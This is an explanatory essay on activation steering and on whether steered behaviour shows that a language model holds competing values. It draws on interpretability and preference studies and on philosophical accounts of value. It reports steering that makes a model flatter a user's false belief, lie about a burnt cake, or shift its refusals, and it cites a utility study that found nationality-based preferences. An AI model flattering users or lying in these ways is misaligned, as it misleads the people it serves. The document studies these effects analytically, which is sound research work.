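# What activation steering can and cannot show about a language model's values

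## How steering works, and the inference drawn from it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes internally as it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. An experimenter adds a fixed vector to these numbers at some layer, and the rest of the computation continues from the altered state. Developers use the method to control tone, refusals and other behaviour. Researchers also use it as evidence about what a model represents, which can easily lead to conclusions about what the model prefers or values.

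*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example of steering. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who believed that their paintings foretold the future. The user had painted a flood six months before one happened and was now afraid to paint disasters. A reply had to balance honesty and kindness. Without steering, the model politely disputed the belief. It attributed the matches to coincidence and selective memory, suggested testing the belief by sealing a dated painting with a witness, and added that the fear was real and worth talking to someone about. The researchers then amplified an internal direction that they had labelled "loving". The new reply credited the user with "extraordinary intuition", called the paintings a gift and recommended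 painting sunrises after storms. When the researchers suppressed the same direction by the same amount, the model disputed the belief more bluntly than it had without steering and left out the remark about the user's fear.

One interpretation of this result is that the model cares about both honesty and kindness, and the experiment shifted the balance between them. Whether the experiment supports that interpretation depends on exactly what the researchers added and what they added it to.

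### The residual stream and its units

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, then passes through a stack of layers (32 in a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the stream at any layer as the token's encoding plus the sum of all earlier layers' contributions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

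The layers pass information to one another by adding to one shared vector, so an experimenter can add to it too. The later layers have no separate channel that would mark the addition as coming from outside the model.

This report uses "unit" for whatever researchers amplify. The simplest unit is a single neuron, which is one number in one layer. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so amplifying one can have mixed effects. A direction is a pattern across the whole vector, so it can involve many neurons at once. Researchers can find a direction using hand-made contrasts, or they can train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds the model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a learned feature, and many of them match something a person can name. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*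 (2026) used two kinds of unit on the same moral judgments: one whole direction for each moral foundation, such as loyalty, and a sum of selected autoencoder features. A direction that steers a behavior need not be the model's only representation of it. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, which a model may represent in several places even though one direction is enough to steer it.

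### Building the vector and setting the dose

Let h be the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, v the steering vector and α a number that sets the strength. The intervention replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

A positive α amplifies the unit and a negative α suppresses it. The experimenter also chooses the layer and the token positions. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, for example, Xu and Sun (2026) add the vector at layer 20 of 32, at the end of the prompt and at every token the model then writes.

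Turner and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 and called it activation addition. They computed v from a single pair of prompts by running the model on "Love" and then on "Hate", recording the residual stream at the same layer both times, and subtracting the second recording from the first. When they added v, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. The abstract of their paper, now titled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), describes the method as "adding a bias to the forward pass", where a forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a neural network, a bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input, so the phrase describes the arithmetic, not what a steered answer reveals.

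Rimsky and colleagues (2024) replaced the single pair with an average over many. They used two-option questions in which one option showed the behaviour of interest and the other did not. This version, contrastive activation addition, is now the usual recipe:

v = (mean activity with the behaviour) − (mean activity without it)

Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to any one prompt, but it leaves every systematic difference between the two sets, including those the experimenter didn't intend. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) applies this method to values. It builds one vector for each value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's inventory, using two sets of replies to dilemmas, one that strongly expresses the value and one that does not.

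The "loving" vector comes from a different method, which involves no choice between honesty and anything else. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with twelve stories on each of a hundred topics. They averaged the residual stream over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the main patterns of variation that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

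The value of α means little on its own because its effect depends on the length of v. Sofroniew and colleagues give the dose as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream at that layer, so the +0.1 in the painting case means that the added vector was a tenth of that length. Xu and Sun instead compare the dose with the average change that a written instruction makes to the same activity, and a dose that is small on one of these scales can be large on the other. The largest dose in their main experiment was between a sixth and a half of the change made by an instruction.

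### Log-odds, ablation and patching

Free-text replies need a judge to score them, but with two fixed options, researchers can read the probabilities of A and B directly from the model just before it writes its answer. They often convert these into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Log-odds are zero when the answers are equally probable, and otherwise their sign shows which answer is more probable.

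The conversion matters because steering tends to look simple on this scale. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model steering as a constant shift in log-odds, the same for every input:

log-odds after = log-odds before + a·m

Here m is the strength of steering and a is a constant fitted to the model and the behaviour. With an added term for the number of examples in the prompt, this rule predicted held-out behaviour closely across five sets of questions (average correlation 0.98), but it fails at large values of m.

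Suppose a model gives the honest answer a probability of 0.80 in one dilemma and 0.99 in another, which are log-odds of about 1.4 and 4.6. Steering that lowers the log-odds by 2 takes the first to −0.6, a probability of 0.35, and the answer flips. It takes the second to 2.6, a probability of 0.93, and the answer stays the same. Whether an answer flips depends on where the model started as well as on the unit.

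Steering adds to a model's activity during a run, while two related techniques, ablation and activation patching, work with activity the model produced itself. Ablation removes a unit's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, to see what the model does without it. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), zeroing 12 of the 1,024 attention heads (the components that carry information between token positions) in Llama-3.1-8B cut lying on request to about the rate of the model's ordinary factual errors. Activation patching copies activity recorded in one run into another. An experimenter might save the residual stream from a run in which the model answers honestly, insert it at the same layer of a run in which it flatters, and see whether the model then answers honestly.

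Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it alone reproduces the behaviour. Steering cannot show that a component is necessary, because it can produce the behaviour by activating one that was inactive in the original run.

### From a flipped answer to competing values

The inference from a result like the painting case to a conflict inside the model has four steps:

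1. Amplifying the unit changes the answer to a value-laden question.
2. The unit therefore carries a value that favours the new answer.
3. The original answer shows an opposed value, which prevailed when nobody intervened.
4. The model therefore has competing values.

The first step is an observation, and it is well supported in the better experiments. The second has more support than its critics sometimes acknowledge. The vector v comes from the model's own activity on text about the concept in question. *Steering Geometry* (2026) states the favourable view that a vector built this way "inherits the model's internal representation of the value". The "loving" direction is also active without steering. In one unsteered reply, to a user who took flickering lights for messages from a dead grandfather, it was strong in the indulgent opening and weaker where the model began to push back.

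Sofroniew and colleagues then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and converted its choices into Elo scores, as used to rate chess players. When they steered with a "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.5 on the words describing half of the activities, the scores of those activities rose by 212 points on average. A "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. The researchers conclude that these directions causally influence the model's preferences. This conclusion concerns what changes the model's choices, but step 2 also requires a claim about what the unit represents.

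Step 3 then seems to follow naturally. If something in the model inclines it to indulge the user, something else must have kept it from doing so in its default reply, and Anthropic does train Claude to be honest. Step 4 only combines the two.

On the rival reading, only step 1 holds. The experimenter added a constant that raised the log-odds of one kind of reply, and the result is not evidence of anything that was there before. Nor does the original answer have to be explained by an opposed value. The log-odds of the new answer were below zero, for whatever reason, and a large enough constant raised them above it. Step 3 also depends on step 2, because without a value supporting the new answer, there is nothing for the original answer to be opposed to.

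Several experiments support the rival explanation. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in its setting, with A, B and C standing for those labels in that order. They then reassigned the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, and applied the same vectors. The vectors still pushed the model towards the old letters (a shift of 3.0 on the researchers' log-likelihood scale) and slightly away from the intended meanings (−0.3). On another dataset, of everyday moral judgments, the effect followed the meaning instead. A flipped answer alone therefore doesn't show whether a vector acted on the letter or the meaning.

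A vector can also track meaning without representing the value it is named after. Xu and Sun built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Written instructions drove the scores for the two frameworks apart, but the vectors moved both scores in the same direction. What the vectors had in common mostly reflected a request to apply an ethical framework, regardless of which one. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, vectors for positive emotions moved one model's answers on a German voter-advice questionnaire to the left, and vectors for negative emotions moved them to the right. Few people would say that the positive-emotion vectors represent left-wing values.

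The sign of α is also a problem for step 2. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) applies a single vector with +α to push towards loyalty and with −α to push towards betrayal. If every successful push exposed a value, just changing the sign of α on a loyalty vector would expose a value of betrayal.

Results that look like a compromise are open to the same doubt. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, a model instructed to be a malicious liar was asked to comment on a slightly burnt cake. With a vector for white lies added, it compared the cake to the work of a Parisian pastry chef. With an honesty vector added as well, it praised the cake but conceded that it was "a bit golden brown". Because the experimenters added both vectors, the mix of kindness and honesty in the second reply may not be the model's own compromise.

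Still, steering does reveal something about a model, so the rival view is too strong. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* points out that most programs would produce nonsense if numbers were added to loosely targeted intermediate memory. The steered model's reply about painting mended hearts was coherent and affectionate, which shows that the later layers already respond to the "loving" direction in an organised way. But this may reflect only a capacity, since a model that has learned from fiction can write villains too. If the four-step argument fails, the model may still have competing values, and that question is as open as it was before the experiment.

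To choose between the readings in a particular case, we need an account of what it would mean for a model to have a value. We also need a more exact definition of "bias", because pushing the model towards a letter is a different finding from changing how good an option seems to it. Neuroscientists face the same problem when a small current through an electrode shifts an animal's choice, and they have developed ways to interpret the shift. Experiments can test whether the effect is specific to this unit and this behaviour, whether two considerations can vary separately and pull against each other, how choices change as the steering gets stronger, whether the steered state falls within the model's natural range, and whether ablating the unit changes the unsteered answer. Some recent work already includes such checks. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) studies a steerable good-versus-bad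 direction, bases the steering strength on the shift that the model shows when it has advance notice of an event, and uses random directions as controls. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering at a natural scale with patching in the activity that the correct prompt produces.

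## What it would be for a model to have a value

The second step of the inference from the painting case was that the "loving" direction carries a value. Whether it does depends on what a value is, which philosophers disagree about. Three of their accounts fit language models well enough to be useful, and each requires different evidence.

On the dispositional account, a value is a stable pattern of choice. A model values honesty if it tends to choose the honest option across many situations. Only choices count as evidence, and they must come from situations varied enough to show that the pattern doesn't depend on one topic or one way of asking.

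Interpretationists hold that a subject's values are whatever best explains and predicts its choices, given its beliefs. If a man walks past the nearest bakery every morning because he thinks it has closed down, he has a stable disposition to avoid it, but the best explanation of his behaviour doesn't include a dislike of its bread. An interpreter therefore has to work out beliefs and values together, which requires some assumption about what the subject gets right. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, trace this "principle of charity" to Donald Davidson, who thought an interpreter must take most of the subject's beliefs to be true, and to David Lewis, who also allowed for errors that we would have made with the same evidence. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, adds pleasant and unpleasant feelings to the facts that an interpretation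 must fit, so that one person's desires can be compared with another's. Nobody knows whether language models have such feelings, so their interpreters must rely mostly on choices.

On the representational account, a value is an internal state that represents how good something is and guides choice because of what it represents. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) call such a state an evaluative representation in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. In their example, a system that represents an ice cream as cold is describing it, while one that represents it as good is evaluating it. The research post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* notes that on many philosophical views, desires are evaluative representations that drive behaviour.

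Philosopher Patrick Butlin's forthcoming chapter "Desire in AI" considers the case for AI desires. Its abstract on PhilPeople mentions that chatbots seem to express desires, that many AI systems arguably pursue goals, and that many learn by reinforcement, which resembles the learning behind human and animal desires. The first two points concern behaviour and the third a system's history. On the representational account, they make it reasonable to look for an evaluative state inside the system, but they don't show that there is one.

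### Coherent choices

The best-known behavioural evidence that models have values comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed them in pairs to 23 models. They asked each model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times, swapping the order of the options, so they got a probability for each pair instead of a single answer.

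They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. In their version, the utility of outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x), and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. This gives

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give a probability of one half, and a large difference gives a probability near zero or one. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that played no part in the fitting, a single ranking accounts for the model's answers.

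The predictions improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the question within software logs. When the largest models gave free-text answers to questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

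On the dispositional account, this is good evidence of values. An interpretationist would first ask what the model believes. The prompt is about the world that each option implies, so a model might favour a rescue in one country because it expects fewer other rescuers there, even if it doesn't value the lives there more.

### Unstable answers

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies directly to the finding about lives. GPT-4o compared lives in the same 11 countries, with every pair of countries shown in both orders. It favoured some countries over others when the scale had four points and no midpoint. On a five-point scale with "No preference" as the midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison, and every country scored exactly 0.50.

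They also gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than countries typically differed in the human data (a standard deviation between countries of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

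These results are compatible with a coherent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of the options, which removes one of the effects that Khan and colleagues measure. The finding about lives is harder to interpret, because two explanations predict both results. GPT-4o may have no preference between nationalities, and the forced choice turns trivial leanings into a ranking. Or it may have a preference but has also learned that ranking lives by nationality is unacceptable, so it chooses the midpoint whenever there is one.

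Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found a similar dependence on format across 24 models. They ranked 16 values for each model twice, once by asking which of two values mattered more in the abstract and once by having the model choose an action in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to choose every time, and about 0.7 when it could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Part of this fall may come from a lack of data, because the researchers excluded neutral answers and some models gave almost nothing else. But when those models had to choose, their dilemma rankings rested largely on choices they would not otherwise have made.

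A coherent ranking may also have little influence outside the questions that produced it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since the work they produced when simply urged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. Their work was worse when the outcome was one the researchers had chosen as harmful than when no outcome was offered, so they were taking the text about the sponsor into account.

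Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that preferences have incentive value or affect behaviour in other contexts. Their warning seems right, but the result doesn't show that the preferences are unreal. A conscientious translator does equally good work for a client whose cause she doesn't care about, and developers train models to be conscientious. The result mainly shows that "a stable pattern of choice" is incomplete until someone specifies the range of situations, because these models have stable preferences over pairs of outcomes that don't affect how well they write.

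### Standards for an internal value

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal what a model believes. To find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely, an experimenter can offer a dollar if one of them is true and see which claim the person picks. A model can't collect the dollar, and it's unclear whether it would care about it. Models now also work as agents, which gives researchers more behaviour to observe, but it doesn't solve the problem of payment. What researchers do have is complete access to a model's internal activity, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for an internal state that works like a belief:

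- **Accuracy:** what researchers decode from the state is mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** paraphrases get the same verdict and negations get the opposite one.
- **Uniformity:** the same decoding works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it determines its output.

No single standard is enough. In earlier work, the same two philosophers tested probes, which are small models trained to read beliefs from a language model's activity. The probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once the sentences included negations. They had apparently learned to detect something that matched truth only in the original sentences.

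Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three conditions for representation in general. The activity must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. The information condition is easy to meet. For example, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that smoke carries information about fire.

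The use condition carries over from belief to value, but it needs an addition. A filter that deletes kind remarks uses information about kindness without valuing kindness. To be a value, a state must also push choices towards what it marks as good. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, suggests such a condition for feelings, which is that the state must motivate an action that implies an evaluation of its object, such as approaching a thing, avoiding it or repeating it. This part of his proposal doesn't depend on consciousness.

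The coherence requirement carries over only partly from beliefs to values. Rewording an option shouldn't change how good it seems, and preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A is incoherent in the way that contradictory beliefs are. However, the logic of "and" doesn't carry over, since one dinner may be good and two dinners bad. Uniformity matters if the model has one overall scale of goodness, but a model with separate states for honesty and kindness could lack uniformity and still have values.

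Accuracy is the hardest to transfer, because there is no answer key for what a model ought to value. Researchers can compare the state with the model's choices, but a state that only describes the task may pass that test. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives the example of a model that prefers maths, whose choices would be predicted by a state that means only "this is a maths problem". It proposes changing what the model prefers, for instance through the prompt, and checking whether the state changes too.

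Error is also possible only relative to a standard. The value network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, estimates how good a position is, and the estimate is wrong if it rates a losing position highly. A language model giving advice has no agreed equivalent of winning. One could use the model's other preferences as the standard, so that a state is in error when it marks as good something the model would otherwise rank low. By that standard, successful steering may cause an error in the model's evaluation instead of revealing a value. Philosophers disagree about whether to require the possibility of error. Herrmann and Levinstein find the requirement redundant for beliefs, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support successful behaviour.

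### What is easily mistaken for a value

A model can have the concept of a value without holding the value. To summarise a novel about a kind nurse, it must represent kindness, but doing so need not make kind replies more likely. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether a feature can be read from the model's activity from whether later computation uses it. The concept of kindness can meet both conditions in the nurse example, since the summary depends on it, and still not be one of the model's values. A concept becomes a value only when the model uses it to favour some options over others.

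Knowledge of a norm is closer to a value, because it concerns what is good or permitted. But a model can know that hosts in some country expect guests to bring a gift and still not favour gifts. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a probe for truth may instead detect what most Westerners believe. Similarly, a probe for what a model favours may detect what people approve of, and the two will coincide in any model trained to behave well. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which the model knows the norm and chooses against it.

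A model's answers can be regular because of a habit of answering rather than a value. Mazeika and colleagues found that in close comparisons GPT-4o often chose the letter A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose B, whichever outcomes the letters stood for. They interpret this as how the models express indifference, because treating such pairs as even splits made the fitted utilities more accurate. But a fixed leaning towards one letter, combined with a weak preference, would produce much the same pattern, and averaging over both orders would improve the fit in that case too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) infers preferences only where there is no such leaning, which requires that two labels for the same alternative receive the same probability.

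A reflex is the extreme case. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks every time, so a dispositional account has to be limited to choices between options, or it would imply that the patient values kicking. An interpretationist can explain the kick more simply by the tap and the nerve. On the representational account, the reflex doesn't express a value because no state marks the kick as good. Butlin gives a similar contrast case, in which past conditioning makes someone turn left at a junction. The turn is an action, but it doesn't imply that the person evaluates the junction or what lies to the left.

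The value may also belong to a persona, the character that the model is playing. Suppose a user asks a model to continue a villain's speech, and it writes that mercy is for the weak. On the dispositional account, the model does not itself hold mercy in contempt if the contempt disappears when the prompt is removed. The interpretationist agrees, because we can predict the next line of the speech by attributing the contempt to the villain, but would wrongly expect cruelty in the next conversation if we attributed it to the model. On the representational account, writing the speech may require only knowledge of how villains talk.

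However, a persona can affect more than a model's wording. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that when a prompt cast Gemma-3-27B as a sadist, harmful requests became its favourite kind of task by far. Gilg and colleagues found that under an evil persona, an internal direction that normally scored benign tasks above harmful ones did the reverse. If that direction is evaluative, the model represented harm as good while it played the part. They also regard the default assistant as a persona, so even "the model values honesty" may be true only of the assistant character. A steering vector that makes a candid reply indulgent could therefore have changed which character is speaking rather than the assistant's values.

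### Competing values, and what steering can add

Steering is more like a drug than a persona prompt, because it bypasses the text the model reads. Suppose a cautious woman starts gambling after taking a medicine and stops when it wears off. On the dispositional account, her values are in the choices she makes without the medicine, so the gambling is almost irrelevant to them. Steered choices are almost irrelevant to an unsteered model's values for the same reason. A dispositionalist has to count only ordinary conditions. A disposition can cover conditions that never arise, as a glass is fragile even if nobody strikes it, but if every possible intervention counted, reversing the loyalty vector would again give the model a value of betrayal. Steering might still suggest which ordinary prompts to try next, and the model's choices on those prompts would be the evidence.

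If a medicine makes a woman gamble, an interpretationist would say that the medicine already explains the gambling. They would attribute a hidden love of risk to her only if it also explained something else, such as what she does on holiday. Likewise, they would attribute a hidden value to a steered model only if it explained behavior that the steering doesn't already explain.

On the representational account, it matters how the drug works. It might make winning seem more likely to her, make gambling seem better, or weaken her ability to stop. If it makes gambling seem better, then she has a state that stands for how good things are, and changing that state changes what she does. That would be a discovery about her, but it wouldn't show that she saw anything good in gambling before. Steering can likewise show that a state in a model is able to guide its choices. We need separate evidence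 from the unsteered model to learn what the state stands for and whether it guides choices when nobody intervenes.

Competing values require more than one such state. Consider a choice between a candid reply and an indulgent one. Let d₁ be how much better the candid reply is in honesty, as the model represents it, and d₂ how much better it is in kindness, which will usually be a negative number. In the simplest case the considerations add up:

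log-odds of the candid reply = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + c

The weights w₁ and w₂ say how much each consideration counts, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on what the replies say. Honesty and kindness are competing values in this choice if three things hold while nobody intervenes:

1. The model has evaluative representations of both differences.
2. Each difference can change while the other stays the same.
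3. The two differences push this choice in opposite directions, so that w₁d₁ and w₂d₂ have opposite signs.

The second condition rules out one scale under two names, and the third rules out values that coexist without competing. The considerations need not add up exactly as they do here, as long as each has its own effect on the choice. A dispositionalist can drop the first condition and use outside ratings of how honest and kind the replies are. Researchers could then look for competition without steering, by rewriting the replies and recording the model's choices.

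Suppose the log-odds of the candid reply are 1.4, as in the earlier example. Honesty might contribute 3.0 and kindness −1.6. The −1.6 might instead come from a constant leaning towards agreeable replies. Or honesty might contribute 1.4 with nothing opposing it. Steering that lowers the log-odds by 2 flips the answer in all three cases, although two values compete only in the first.

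## What it means to say that steering adds a bias

Steering always adds a bias in the arithmetical sense. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as changing the constant vector that a layer adds while leaving the layer's weights unchanged.

Someone who says that the "loving" vector only added a bias to the reply about the paintings usually means that it pushed the model towards an indulgent reply without changing how much weight the model gave to kindness relative to honesty. This claim is vague, because the vector could change the answer directly or change something that the model takes into account before answering.

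### Four kinds of shift

A request that might do harm makes a simpler example than the paintings, since we can treat the model as either complying or declining. Let H be the harm of the request and B its benefit, as the model represents them. Then

log-odds of declining = wH·H − wB·B + b

This has the same form as the model of the candid reply, with weights wH and wB and a constant b. The constant is a single number, the leaning that remains when a request has neither harm nor benefit, and shouldn't be confused with the bias vector of a layer. Steering could change this choice in four ways:

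- A response bias adds to b by favouring an answer, such as the letter A or the word "Sorry", whatever the request says.
- An input bias adds a constant to H or B, so the model chooses as if the request were more harmful or more useful than it would otherwise take it to be.
- Reweighting changes wH or wB relative to the other.
- Disruption shrinks both weights towards zero, so the content of the request makes less difference.

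Suppose wH = 0.8, wB = 0.5 and b = 0, and a request has H = 4 and B = 8. The log-odds of declining are 3.2 − 4 = −0.8, so the probability of declining is 31%. If steering adds 1.6 to b, the log-odds become 0.8 and the probability 69%. If steering instead raises wH to 1.2, the log-odds are 4.8 − 4 = 0.8, and the probability is again 69%. One shifted answer therefore can't show whether the model now leans towards declining or gives harm more weight.

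Varying the stakes can distinguish a larger b from a larger weight on harm. On a request with no harm and no benefit, the larger b gives an 83% chance of declining, while the larger weight gives 50% because there is no harm to multiply. If we double the harm and benefit of the original request, the larger b gives 50% and the larger weight gives 83%. The table also includes the other kinds of shift, and its last column uses a change of answer format explained below.

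| Probability of declining | H = 4, B = 8 | H = 0, B = 0 | H = 8, B = 16 | H = 4, B = 8, letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31% | 50% | 17% | 31% |
| Response bias (1.6 towards one letter) | 69% | 83% | 50% | 8% |
| Input bias (H too high by 2) | 69% | 83% | 50% | 69% |
| Reweighting (wH from 0.8 to 1.2) | 69% | 50% | 83% | 69% |
| Disruption (both weights halved) | 40% | 50% | 31% | 40% |

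Disruption can reverse a model's answer when b is not zero. In this table b is zero, so disruption can only bring the probability of declining closer to 50%. Take a model with b = 0.8 whose harm and benefit terms together contribute −1.6. It also starts at −0.8, or a 31% probability of declining. If steering removes its sensitivity to both considerations, only b remains, and the probability rises to 69%. An observer might conclude that the model had become more cautious about harm, when it had in fact stopped responding to harm. This is a risk at high doses. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) advises researchers to stay below the strength at which a model's output becomes effectively independent of the prompt.

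Xu and colleagues separate disruption from a change in preference by comparing the probabilities of two sensible responses, such as a favourable and an unfavourable review of a restaurant. The ratio of the probabilities measures the model's preference between the reviews, and their sum measures how likely the model is to write either one instead of something else. Strong steering moved the ratio in the intended direction but lowered the sum. This measure detects incoherent output, but a model could still write fluent reviews after it had stopped considering the quality of the food.

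To show reweighting, researchers have to fit a choice model across a range of stakes. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) does this for models steered towards fear. For gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss, it plots the boundary at which a model accepts half the time. Under the additive model used here, a greater weight on losses would tilt that boundary, while a constant reluctance to gamble would shift it without tilting it.

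### Changing the answer format

Varying the stakes doesn't separate a response bias from an input bias, as the matching 83% and 50% in the table show. Let k be the amount that steering adds to H and r the amount by which it favours the answer "decline". Then

log-odds of declining = wH·(H + k) − wB·B + b + r = wH·H − wB·B + (b + wH·k + r)

k and r affect the choice only through the sum wH·k + r. An overestimate of harm by 2 and a push of 1.6 towards declining give the same probability on every request, so testing more requests can't distinguish them.

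Swapping the meanings of the answer letters can distinguish a bias towards a letter from a bias towards declining. Suppose the model replies with A to decline and B to comply, and steering adds 1.6 to the log-odds of A. After the swap, steering favours complying, and the log-odds of declining fall to −0.8 − 1.6 = −2.4, a probability of 8%. If steering had instead made the request seem more harmful, the model would still decline 69% of the time, now by answering B. When both biases are present, half the difference between the log-odds of declining in the two formats gives the bias towards the letter.

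Psychologists use the same method on people. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, showed 32 participants a striped patch and asked whether it pointed up or down relative to an imagined mark on its right. On other trials, participants imagined the mark on the left, so the same tilt called for the opposite key. In the researchers' model, as in the one above, sensory and decisional bias combine into a single term, and they can be separated only by changing the mapping from tilt to key. Using both mappings, the researchers found a sensory bias in 30 participants and a decisional bias in 15. Thothathri, Talluri and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Choice from Motor Response Reduces Choice-History Effects*, use a related method to separate choice from motor response in monkeys.

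Linares and colleagues also considered an objection that applies to language models. Participants might have preferred the answer "clockwise", whichever key expressed it, while having no preference for either key. Reversing the keys would then make this preference look like a sensory bias. The researchers therefore added a task in which participants instead judged whether the patch was aligned with the mark. The sensory biases estimated from the two tasks agreed closely across participants (correlation 0.81), so a preference for "clockwise" was unlikely to explain them.

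A language model can likewise have a response bias toward a letter, a word such as "expected", or refusing in general. Swapping letters detects only the first. To detect the others, researchers need a new question to which the same judgment would give a different answer.

### Why it is easy to shift an answer

Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a linear readout. It multiplies each number in the residual stream h by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds. If u is the vector of these weights, the log-odds are u·h. Adding a steering vector v at dose α gives

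u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v)

The last term doesn't contain h, so steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every input, as a change in b would. The size of the shift depends on the dose, the lengths of the two vectors and the cosine of the angle between them. Only a vector at a right angle to u has no effect. A vector whose cosine with u is 0.1 has the same effect, at ten times the dose, as a vector of equal length that points along u. The derivation doesn't require v to represent anything relevant to the question.

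*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) compares steering vectors in a model that faces choices involving pain and pleasure. Steering along a direction aligned with the scores of the answers had a large effect on the choice. Steering along a direction from pain to pleasure, built from the model's own activity, shifted the choice consistently one way but by less, and had almost no effect at low steering strengths. A representation can therefore be relevant to a choice and still change it less than a vector aligned with the answer scores does.

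Overlap with a shared readout could also explain why quite different vectors sometimes have the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that amplifying geometrically distinct refusal directions produced similar refusal rates, and calls this a "shared refusal knob". The steered models differed mainly in how they phrased their refusals. If each direction overlaps with the same readout, we would expect similar rates, and the differences in phrasing could come from the rest of each vector. But the directions might also converge on a common computation in later layers before reaching any readout.

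The derivation assumes that only a linear readout follows the vector. Experimenters usually add v well before the end of the model, and the layers after it are nonlinear. Imagine that one component in a later layer outputs max(0, H − 3), so its output is 0 for any harm below 3. If steering adds 3 to its input, it outputs H instead. Requests with H = 1 and H = 2, which both gave an output of 0 before steering, now give 1 and 2, so adding a constant has made the model more sensitive to harm.

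Steering can also reweight through attention. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing a query vector, q, with that token's key vector. If steering adds αv to the query, the score for a token with key kᵢ changes from q·kᵢ to q·kᵢ + α(v·kᵢ). Tokens whose keys overlap with v gain influence, and the others lose it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that steering queries reroutes attention in this way, and that the rerouting underlies much of the accompanying loss of general ability. In the painting case, a similar shift could make the model draw more on the user's account of being afraid and less on the details that count against a prophecy.

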